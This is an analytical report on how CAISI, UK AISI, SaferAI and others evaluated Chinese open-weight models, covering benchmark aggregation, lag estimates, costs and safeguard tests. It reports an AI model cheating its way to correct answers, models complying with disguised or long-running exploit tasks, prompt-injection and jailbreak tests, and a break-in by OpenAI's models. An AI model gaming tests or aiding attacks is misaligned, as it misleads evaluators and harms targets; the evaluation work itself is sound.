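| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Aggregate score | All five | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, which does not publish the part used here. In PortBench, which CAISI built and has not released, a model must rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking-contest problems that CAISI selected from a training platform at Arizona State University.

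On these three tests, V4 Pro averaged 41% and Opus 4.6 averaged 56%. On the other six, V4 Pro averaged 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87.2%. That does not make the three tests outliers, because most of the other six are so easy for current models that they leave little room for a difference to appear. For example, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 tied at 96% on PUMaC, a mathematics contest, but this does not show that they are equally good at mathematics.

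### How nine percentages become one score

CAISI combined the results with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for school exams. The theory uses the same set of answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. In CAISI's analysis, the students are 35 AI models and the questions are the individual tasks in 16 benchmarks. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, because shared tasks put them on one scale.

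CAISI used the simplest version. A model with ability θ attempts a task with difficulty δ and succeeds with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If ability equals difficulty, p is one half. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The difficulty cancels out, so a given gap in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

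CAISI then rescaled the scores to resemble the Elo ratings used in chess, where 400 points mean a tenfold change in odds. If two models' scores differ by D points, the ratio of their odds is 10^(D/400). A 200-point difference therefore multiplies the odds by √10, or about 3.2, which CAISI rounds to three.

On a task that V4 Pro, with a score of 800, solves half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. Opus 4.6 scores 199 points higher, so its odds are 10^(199/400), or about 3.1 to 1, and it should succeed about 76% of the time. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher, so its odds are about 14 to 1 and it should succeed about 93% of the time. On an easier task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 97% for Opus 4.6 and 99% for GPT-5.5. The same difference in score produces a much smaller difference in success rate on easy tasks, which is a good reason to prefer CAISI's scale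 to a plain average of percentages.

The formula makes the strong assumption that a model with a higher score than another will do better on every task. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, and a single ability score cannot represent a model that is better at mathematics and worse at hacking. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes a common two-parameter version, which also estimates how sharply each task separates strong models from weak ones. That would let a badly designed task count for less, but each model would still get only one ability score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* adds that a model can fail easy tasks and pass much harder ones, yet still get an ordinary score. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects more generally that treating the gap as a single "distance" obscures which capabilities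 open models have matched.

The aggregate score also depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. If those weights apply to the nine tests V4 Pro took, the single tests for hacking and abstract reasoning each count for a fifth of the total, PortBench for a tenth, and each mathematics contest for a fifteenth. V4 Pro did badly on the first three, which together carry half the weight. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, blame those three tests for the huge gap in the aggregate score. Weighting the domains equally is defensible, since otherwise CAISI could have raised DeepSeek's score by adding a fourth mathematics contest, but the ± 28 does not account for how a different weighting would change the score.

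### From points to months

CAISI converted 800 points into eight months by finding the American model that had performed about as well as V4 Pro, which was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. It also drew trend lines through each country's strongest models, and the American line tends to run about eight months ahead.

One advantage of looking back like this is that the result does not depend on how good the newest American model is. If OpenAI had held GPT-5.5 back until the summer, V4 Pro would still have matched GPT-5. But for the same reason, the figure cannot be used to forecast when a Chinese model will match GPT-5.5.

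Converting a gap in points into months depends on how fast the American frontier was moving. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the frontier rose about 33 points a month in the six months to Opus 4.6, for a gain of some 200, then about 130 a month in the roughly two months to GPT-5.5, for a gain of 261. Including models missing from CAISI's table might make the rise look steadier. A deficit of 100 points could therefore mean three months or less than one, depending on when it occurs. Epoch AI, a research group whose index also combines many benchmarks, provides another example. It finds that the best open models since January 2026 have trailed the closed frontier by 8 points on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, yet Epoch puts the average lag at four months.

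CAISI's method also assumes that two models with the same total are equally capable in some useful sense. V4 Pro and GPT-5 look rather different on individual tests. Four benchmarks appear both in CAISI's V4 Pro results and in the table NIST published with the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation in December 2025. V4 Pro did better than GPT-5 on all four, by 11 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 3 to 5 on GPQA and two mathematics contests. CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two evaluations. If it did not, GPT-5 must have scored higher than V4 Pro on other tests in the suite.

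*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, measures the lag on each benchmark as the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. In the comments, a reader asked what V4 Pro's 46% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, would imply. In November 2025, closed models first passed the highest thresholds that V4 Pro later crossed, which gives a lag of five months. Lower thresholds gave lags of eight or nine months. V4 Pro was 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on this test mainly because closed models had improved so quickly.

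Other measurements also put the gap at less than eight months, or don't show it growing as CAISI's chart does. According to Brand and Lambert, Epoch's index has shown a gap of three to seven months since DeepSeek R1. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared CAISI's chart with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a commercial model-testing company, and found that the gap on that index had held fairly steady. Measured in points, it has shrunk. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the best open models scored 54, V4 Pro scored 52 and GPT-5.5 scored 60. A year earlier, the best open model was 13 points behind. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) concluded from UK AISI's work on hacking that the gap in hacking ability was shrinking too.

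A six-point gap on an index like this can hide much larger gaps on individual tests. Artificial Analysis found that the three leading open models scored 4% to 12% on research-level physics problems, while GPT-5.5 scored 27%. On a hard test of coding agents, the open models scored 43% to 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 61%. The index also changes as its makers replace old tests. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 was an average of ten benchmarks. By the summer the index had nine, and *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives the April model, V4 Pro, a score of 44 on it, eight points below its earlier score, although its weights had not changed.

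### Tests that nobody can study for and tests that anybody can rerun

CAISI anticipated the charge that it had picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad, and said it had committed to its suite beforehand instead of choosing benchmarks by their results. That rules out the crudest kind of cherry-picking, but the suite could still lean toward subjects in which Chinese models were already known to be weak. NIST's December table shows that the suite had changed. CAISI had dropped CVE-Bench, Cybench, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU, and its additions included ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. The motive was probably innocent, since models were scoring close to the maximum on the two knowledge tests, but outsiders have to trust CAISI about the timing. CAISI could remove the doubt next time by publishing a hash of its list of tests before the model comes out, and the list itself afterwards.

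CAISI's second defense is that it ran the model properly. It loaded V4 Pro on rented data-center chips and followed DeepSeek's recommendations on randomness, context length, system prompt and maximum reasoning effort. It then repeated DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond test and got 90%, close to the 90.1% DeepSeek had reported. A wrong chat format or a faulty copy of the weights would probably have lowered that score, so the match is evidence against such errors. It is weaker evidence that the setup worked for tasks involving tools. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions, which a model answers in one go, while PortBench and the hacking problems require it to run commands over many steps. An error in how the scaffold passed results back to V4 Pro could ruin a long task without affecting the GPQA score.

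The best argument for CAISI's result is that developers are unlikely to have trained their models on its private tests. The LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks suggests that this matters, since open models were about four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The results for recent years changed little when the comparison included only Chinese open models. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore close to the gap on private benchmarks generally.

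*How far behind are open models* also lists reasons to think that private tests exaggerate the gap. Testers often use a third-party host to keep their questions away from Chinese servers, and the host may run the open model slightly wrong. CAISI avoided that problem by running the weights itself, but another bias could affect its results. Testing a hosted American model may leak private questions, which doesn't happen with a downloaded Chinese model. The LessWrong post suggests that such exposure may have inflated closed models' scores on ARC-AGI. The post's own method also has weaknesses, because many of the older scores come from developers, and Claude Opus 4.7, a closed American model, made the initial judgments about which data points to accept.

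Because PortBench is private, nobody outside CAISI can rerun it or notice if CAISI wrote an ambiguous instruction or a faulty grader. DeepSeek's 30 private coding tasks have the same problem, and DeepSeek used them to grade its own model. Publishing PortBench would let outsiders check it, but within a few months it would also make the test useless for new models.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should publish results for each question, not only averages. For PortBench, CAISI could release each model's score on each task, with tasks identified only by number. Outsiders could then check whether a few tasks produced the 16-point gap and refit the ability scores with other weights, without seeing the questions. The scores would not show whether a task was fair, so CAISI could also retire and publish a third of the tasks each year,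 or let a neutral group inspect the tests under a confidentiality agreement. Artificial Analysis faces the same choice, and in October 2026 it built most of its index on private datasets for the first time.

### Cheaper this time

In September 2025, CAISI reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. But when it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which has a similar aggregate score (749 to V4 Pro's 800), V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. The differences ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. CAISI listed this result among its key findings, which suggests that embarrassing DeepSeek was not its only aim.

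The comparison is narrow. CAISI excluded every American model that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The price rule could distort the result in either direction, because it removes expensive models that V4 Pro would easily beat, but also models that cost more per token and finish the job in far fewer tokens. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, and left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons.

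DeepSeek's models had become more expensive to run. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) reports that running the whole index cost $1,071 with V4 Pro and $71 with its predecessor, V3.2. V4 Pro costs more per token and was among the most verbose models Artificial Analysis had tested. The reversal therefore probably has more to do with what American developers now charge for a model of similar ability.

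An agent working through a long task repeatedly rereads its earlier steps, and hosts charge a reduced rate for this repeated text. In its calculation, CAISI used a rate of $0.0145 per million tokens for V4 Pro. A week earlier, Artificial Analysis had listed $0.145, ten times as much. Either DeepSeek cut the price in between or someone misplaced a decimal point. Suppose that an agent rereads a million tokens, takes in 50,000 new ones and writes 20,000. At the other prices in CAISI's table, V4 Pro would cost 17 cents at the lower rate and 30 cents at the higher one, compared with about 20 cents for GPT-5.4 mini.

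### What another run could settle

SWE-Bench Verified is the easiest place to start, because the test is public and both DeepSeek and CAISI ran it. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro, and CAISI measured 74%. For Opus 4.6 the figures were 80.8% and 79%, a much smaller drop. CAISI gives much the same reasons for its lower scores as it did in 2025, including scaffolding and token budgets. It allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task, while DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps in its own scaffold. Since V4 Pro tends to write at length, a fixed budget may have cut it off more often than Opus 4.6. A laboratory with the weights could raise the budget, then swap the scaffold, to see which change closes the gap between the two V4 Pro scores.

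The hacking score could also be more precise. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 problems and used the item response model to estimate its results on the rest. This is sound in principle, because other models' results show how hard the skipped problems are. If CAISI had run a quarter of the 285 once each, the standard error would be about 5.5 points, which is large but well below the 14-point gap to Opus 4.6. Someone with CAISI's list of problems could run them all.

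Brand and Lambert object that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. The difference probably matters little. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that the official scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, about 69% and 85%, were each about six points above CAISI's, so the gap between the two models is 16 points by either method. V4 Pro's score would presumably rise by a similar amount under the official method. The ARC Prize Foundation, which belongs to neither government, could remove the doubt by running the model.

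Rerunning the tests cannot settle which scaffold CAISI should use. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent so that the comparison would be even. Brand and Lambert want each model tested in the software it was trained to work with, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and with prompts written for it. That would come closer to measuring what a skilled user can get out of each model, but they are not sure what results it would produce. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier in practice than Lambert does, even though they wrote the same newsletter from the same scores.

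Evaluators must also decide how much weight to give each benchmark, and V4 Pro's test results cannot settle that choice. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by an average of 4.8 percentage points if all nine benchmarks count equally, and by 7.7 points if the five domains count equally, as in CAISI's method. A defense ministry might reasonably give hacking more than a fifth of the total weight, which would put V4 Pro further behind. A university that wants a mathematics tutor would give hacking no weight, and on CAISI's own numbers it should choose V4 Pro over Opus 4.6.

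## GLM-5.2 tested by several institutions

Z.ai, founded in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. Within nine days, two private security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had tested the model and found it on par with leading American models at security investigations and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI, UK AISI and the nonprofit SaferAI tested it over the following weeks.

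Each of the three institutions chose its own tasks and its own way of running GLM-5.2, so together their tests are close to a natural experiment. Results that agree despite those differences probably reflect the model rather than the tester, while conflicting results probably come from how each institution ran its tests.

### Two laboratories arrive at Opus 4.6

AISI ran GLM-5.2 on its 70 narrow tasks, which each test a single skill such as reverse engineering or cryptography. The model did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. The top level has only eight tasks with five attempts each, so the standard error there could be as high as √(0.25/40), or 7.9 percentage points.

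CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, using different tasks. One of its tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and awards credit for each stage of a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the credit across 41 vulnerabilities. It also solved 39.3% of the hacking-contest problems in CTF-Archive-Diamond. Opus 4.6 scored 46% on those problems in CAISI's spring evaluation of DeepSeek, but chance alone could produce a gap of eight points if both scores have a standard error of 2.9 points. CAISI compared the two models using an item response model that also draws on older tests.

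CAISI and AISI were not fully independent. CAISI ran its agents in Inspect, testing software that AISI develops, so a flaw in Inspect could distort both sets of results. The two agencies also belong to allied governments. Still, they used different tasks and budgets and matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model, which is better evidence than either result alone.

CAISI's and AISI's token budgets are hard to compare because the two institutes seem to count reread text differently. CAISI allowed one million "weighted" tokens per contest problem. It counts tokens the model writes in full and new tokens it reads at 23%, then adds 2% of all input, including text the agent rereads at every step. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and has a total input of 20 million therefore uses 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 715,000 weighted tokens. AISI set a higher limit, 2.5 million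 tokens, but seems to count reread text in full. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost it about $85, or 85 cents per million tokens. Anthropic charges far more than that for newly written text, so the count probably includes a lot of rereading. If so, the agent in the example would have used about eight times AISI's limit.

GLM-5.2 did less well in AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires a model to complete 32 steps through a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer simulations, and because a stall may come from poor planning as well as poor hacking. The simulated networks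 also have no human defenders.

AISI combined results from the two kinds of test to estimate an overall lag of four to seven months. It had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months in tests of open models released between January and September 2025. Those earlier tests were internal, so outsiders cannot check how much of the narrowing came from the models.

AISI also applies the estimate to DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it fits that model's results less well. On the narrow tasks, V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. In The Last Ones, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models at the time, so V4-Pro's lag on that test must be longer than seven months. AISI's caveat about its limited elicitation applies to both open models, so more thorough elicitation might show shorter lags.

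A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both tested with their developers' filters off. AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in ability ever in those two models that April, and it warns that its estimate cannot be used to predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

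The open models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with 28 cents for V4-Pro. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices, although it didn't run the open models on the developers' own services. A 100-million-token run with V4-Pro cost $1.19, or 1.2 cents per million tokens. CAISI and Artificial Analysis had listed prices for V4-Pro's reread text that differed by a factor of ten. AISI's figure fits only the lower price, so DeepSeek had probably cut it.

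### How CAISI ran the weights

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers it controlled, as it had done with DeepSeek's models. It did not use an API from Z.ai or any other company. CAISI warns that tests through an API could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. AISI also avoided the developers' own services.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in FP8, which stores each weight in eight bits instead of the original sixteen. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3, which has the same architecture, has 753 billion parameters, so the weights take up about 750 gigabytes in FP8 and twice that at sixteen bits. CAISI chose FP8 because Z.ai appeared to use it for its own customers. This was a sensible choice for a foreign tester, since Z.ai can hardly object to a test of the version it sells.

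CAISI then followed Z.ai's recommended settings, including a special prompt for mathematics. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating but contains no mathematics, so it may simply make the answers easier to grade. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 97.8% on two mathematics contests and 98.6% on the third, level with the best American models. Its scores were 5 to 10% lower when the prompt was left out. A 5% drop would have put it below DeepSeek V4 Pro and all three American models in CAISI's table on every contest. A tester could therefore have omitted the prompt without breaking any rule and reported that Z.ai was behind in mathematics.

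As a check, CAISI reproduced two scores that Z.ai had published, on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest. CAISI says the match also shows that FP8 did not significantly reduce performance, but that depends on which version Z.ai tested. If Z.ai tested the sixteen-bit version, the match is good evidence that rounding to FP8 barely lowers scores on such questions. If Z.ai also used FP8, the match shows only that CAISI had set the model up properly. CAISI could have removed the doubt by running the sixteen-bit version on a single benchmark.

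As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, matching scores on tests like these are a poor check on results for long tasks with tools. Z.ai made a better check possible in August by publishing its own cyber scores. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reproduces a table from Z.ai's model card in which GLM-5.2 gets 24.4% on ExploitBench. CAISI's score was 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. CAISI's setup may explain some of it, since CAISI had rebuilt the test in Inspect and capped each attempt at 300 messages. The American agency and the Chinese company differ by three points, which is small next to the 19 points between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

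### Whether GLM-5.2 refuses to help with hacking

SaferAI's verdict on safety appears to differ. It queried GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API, and the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI broadly agreed with the government laboratories on ability, placing GLM-5.2 a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

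CAISI, by contrast, found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests, which CAISI had written as single questions with a clearly harmful or unauthorized purpose. But the model never refused in CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks, in which an agent works for up to 300 turns to develop an attack. The apparent conflict between SaferAI and CAISI therefore also exists within CAISI's own results. Because CAISI ran both tests on downloaded weights, a difference between the API and the weights is not needed to explain it.

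| Tester and model | How the tester ran it | What the tester asked | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights | 30 single requests with a stated malicious purpose | Most |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights | 10 long exploit-development tasks | None |
| SaferAI, GLM-5.2 | Z.ai's API | Offensive-hacking and dual-use biology tasks | None |
| Irregular, GLM-5.3 | Downloaded weights | 13 simulated multistage attacks | None |

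The last row comes from a test of GLM-5.3, the next model in the series. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes the test, which was run by Irregular, an AI security firm. Irregular used the officially released weights and, like SaferAI, saw no refusals.

Testing through an API would normally produce more refusals, because the host's filters add refusals to the model's own. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a study of how models handle safe and risky security tasks, counted the two kinds separately for several closed American models. The host had blocked the request or switched to another model in 5,586 of 5,614 refusals, or 99.5%. All ten refusals by MiMo V2.6 Pro, an open Chinese model, also came from its host's filter. If Z.ai had such filters on its API when SaferAI ran its tests, they let the tasks through. CAISI could not have learned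 this from the weights.

That leaves the tasks themselves. One of CAISI's two hacking tests states a malicious purpose in a single question, while the other gives a long technical job without stating a malicious purpose. CAISI attributes the difference in refusals to the stated purpose. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and tested a newer model, GLM-5.3, but its later results closely fit this explanation. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that the model refused Anthropic's plainly harmful requests but complied in 64% of cases when a request came with a misleading cover story.

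The length of a task may also matter, because each step of an exploit can look like ordinary debugging. A tester could separate the effect of length from that of stated purpose by repeating the ten ExploitBench tasks with a malicious purpose stated at the start. Anyone with the weights could do this, since ExploitBench is public. Only CAISI can run the opposite experiment, removing the stated purpose from the 30 requests, because it keeps them private. Z.ai therefore can't rerun the CAISI test in which its safeguards looked strong, though it can rerun the ExploitBench test, in which they looked weak.

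The disagreement about biology is harder to resolve. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones, so it must have refused some. SaferAI saw no refusals. The testers probably got different results because they asked different questions. But in this case neither tester ran two kinds of task on the same setup, so a difference between the API and the weights could also explain the results.

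In its safeguard tests, CAISI left the American companies' filters on because the public gets those models with filters. It ran GLM-5.2 without any because someone who downloads it would run it that way. The comparison reflects how people use the models, but it does not show whose weights are better trained to refuse. In *CyberDualEval*, Opus 4.8 worked through an average of 246,873 tokens before a refusal, and every refusal came from a filter, so the model had been going along with the task until the filter stopped it. CAISI's capability tests also suggest that Opus 4.8 carries out such tasks when no filter stops it. With its filters off and its refusal training intact, it scored 38.1% on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.2. The American models' safeguard advantage in these agentic tasks therefore seems to come largely from filters, which a developer cannot attach to weights it gives away.

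People also disagree about whether a refusal is a good result. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in July, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after the guardrails on American models blocked its requests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that this was overstated, because attackers change tactics faster than a hospital can. The scores in *CyberDualEval* offer some support for both views. Under one of the study's thresholds for success, three open-weight models scored highest on both safe security work (62 to 68%) and risky work (59 to 64%). Under another, Opus 5.5 overtook one of the three on safe work.

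### Results in Z.ai's favor

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known agent hijacking attacks, and none of them worked. The tests used four malicious goals and hid the instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. DeepSeek's models had done badly in CAISI's agent hijacking tests in 2025.

A developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public, so CAISI also used an automated system to search for new attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 resisted more attempts than the other open models CAISI tested, but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test is more informative but narrower, because it covered only one malicious goal and one hiding place for the attack, with five runs per model. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust". CAISI added no filters to GLM-5.2, so any robustness comes from the weights and is available to everyone who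 downloads them.

Jailbreaks did not help much either. CAISI tried 30 public ones and used the most effective for each model. For GLM-5.2, even the best one tended to make answers to malicious hacking requests less detailed. This result is much better than DeepSeek's in 2025, although the questions were different. CAISI still describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusal training.

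NIST published the assessment on July 17, nine days after CAISI finished it, with a summary that does not mention adversaries or include a statement from the Commerce Secretary. It opens by saying that GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release, so an American agency was acknowledging that a Chinese company probably had the best open model. It calls the results on safeguards and security "mixed".

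The full report also prints Z.ai's claims beside CAISI's findings, so readers can see where the two differ, which was harder in 2025. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private software test. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in the spring. CAISI took Z.ai's claims from a blog post that Z.ai had written before the test, so printing them did not give Z.ai a chance to reply to the findings.

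### Z.ai's silence and the delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai did not respond to Axios in June, when the private firms' tests came out and Graphistry suggested that the company had illegally copied abilities from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. It also did not answer TechCrunch's questions about SaferAI's findings. The Next Web reports that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

Z.ai's next release looked more like an answer. On August 14, the company announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks, saying it needed time to test and strengthen its controls because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, who said they knew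 of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. It also lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks.

Z.ai may have read the foreign reports, but there is no good evidence that they caused the delay. The timing is consistent with foreign influence, since CAISI had reported four weeks earlier that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits. But Z.ai's own test results were a sufficient reason for the delay. According to Cornelißen, Z.ai wrote in the model card that GLM-5.3's hacking abilities had grown faster than it expected, and reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, more than double the predecessor's. Press accounts attribute the delay to these internal results, and none mentions CAISI, AISI or SaferAI.

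Z.ai did change one reporting practice. In July, CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2. In August, Z.ai published scores for both models on a public cyber test that CAISI had used. The timing may be a coincidence, because a company that advertises a model's skill at finding security flaws would want such scores anyway.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on August 28 without screening and monitoring, which only a host can provide. It tried to address part of this problem through the license. GLM-5.2 had the permissive MIT license, but GLM-5.3's license requires some large companies that sell access to the model to go through a Z.ai security review, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. This requirement may influence commercial hosts, but not a criminal with a private copy. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the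 released weights.

Training to reject malicious tasks is the only protection on Z.ai's list that remains in the model when others download the weights, and the later tests suggest that this training had limited effect. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks and completed three of them at least once. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 refused blunt requests but often accepted disguised ones, much as GLM-5.2 had refused CAISI's overt requests and accepted its exploit tasks. CAISI's report, if it influenced Z.ai at all, did not lead the company to fix the first weakness on CAISI's list. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, in The Straits Times, reports that Z.ai did not immediately reply when asked about Irregular's results.

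## Joint tests among allies, from the institute network to Kimi K3

On July 23, 2026, six days after CAISI published its results for GLM-5.2, CAISI and UK AISI jointly published an assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists earlier joint tests by the two institutes, from late 2024, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both institutes had also taken part in a network of friendly governments that runs joint tests of AI models.

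The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

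### One Llama model in three laboratories

The network's first exercise was in October and November 2024. Institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They deliberately used public benchmarks that were probably too easy, because they wanted to compare their own methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes what went wrong.

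On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Singapore's score was 89.9% and the American score was 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found that they had set different limits on reasoning length and extracted the final answer differently. A correct solution counts as wrong if the limit cuts it off or the software misses the number. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the British score was 94.8%.

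The institutes' original gap of 6.5 points was about as large as the gap between DeepSeek's and CAISI's scores for V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified. The institutes could explain their gap because each was willing to show the others its logs.

They found a larger gap on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to check whether a model makes up answers. It was scored by F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it gives. The UK got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, though Singapore added four examples. The Americans asked for reasoning and spent extra time improving the prompt. Because the gap came from elicitation, there was no bug to fix, and the teams reported the range of scores and discussed the trade-offs. In a test between rivals, someone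 who gave one country's model the American prompt and the other's the British prompt could produce a gap of about nine points between two identical models.

Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, a knowledge test in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute wrote its examples of reasoning in English even when testing other languages, which may have widened the gap. Native speakers could have written better examples, and the network's next exercise relied on native speakers.

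### Who judges the answers

In the second exercise, in the months before February 2025, the network tested whether two models' safeguards work in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) names the models as Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight, and gives both models' sizes as 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2, but the Mistral Large models released by then have 123 billion, so a laboratory repeating the test would first have to ask which Mistral model the network used. The test questions are public, but the paper reports the results under the labels "Model A" and "Model B".

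Singapore led the work and ran the tests in all ten languages. Other members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and their native speakers judged the answers. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. The United States did not take part.

On average, annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japan's run, prompt-injection attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

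The lessons about scoring are probably more useful. The network used another AI model as an automatic judge and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. For one set of prompts, Japanese annotators read 400 answers from each of the two models. They judged 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, but the automatic judge caught only 41 of these. For the second model, it caught 11 of 30. It never flagged an answer that the annotators accepted. A laboratory relying on the automatic judge would have reported that 10% of the first model's answers were unacceptable, compared with the annotators' 20%. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have influenced them. The Japanese team recommended hiding the verdicts, and in the next exercise Singapore kept them off the main annotation sheet.

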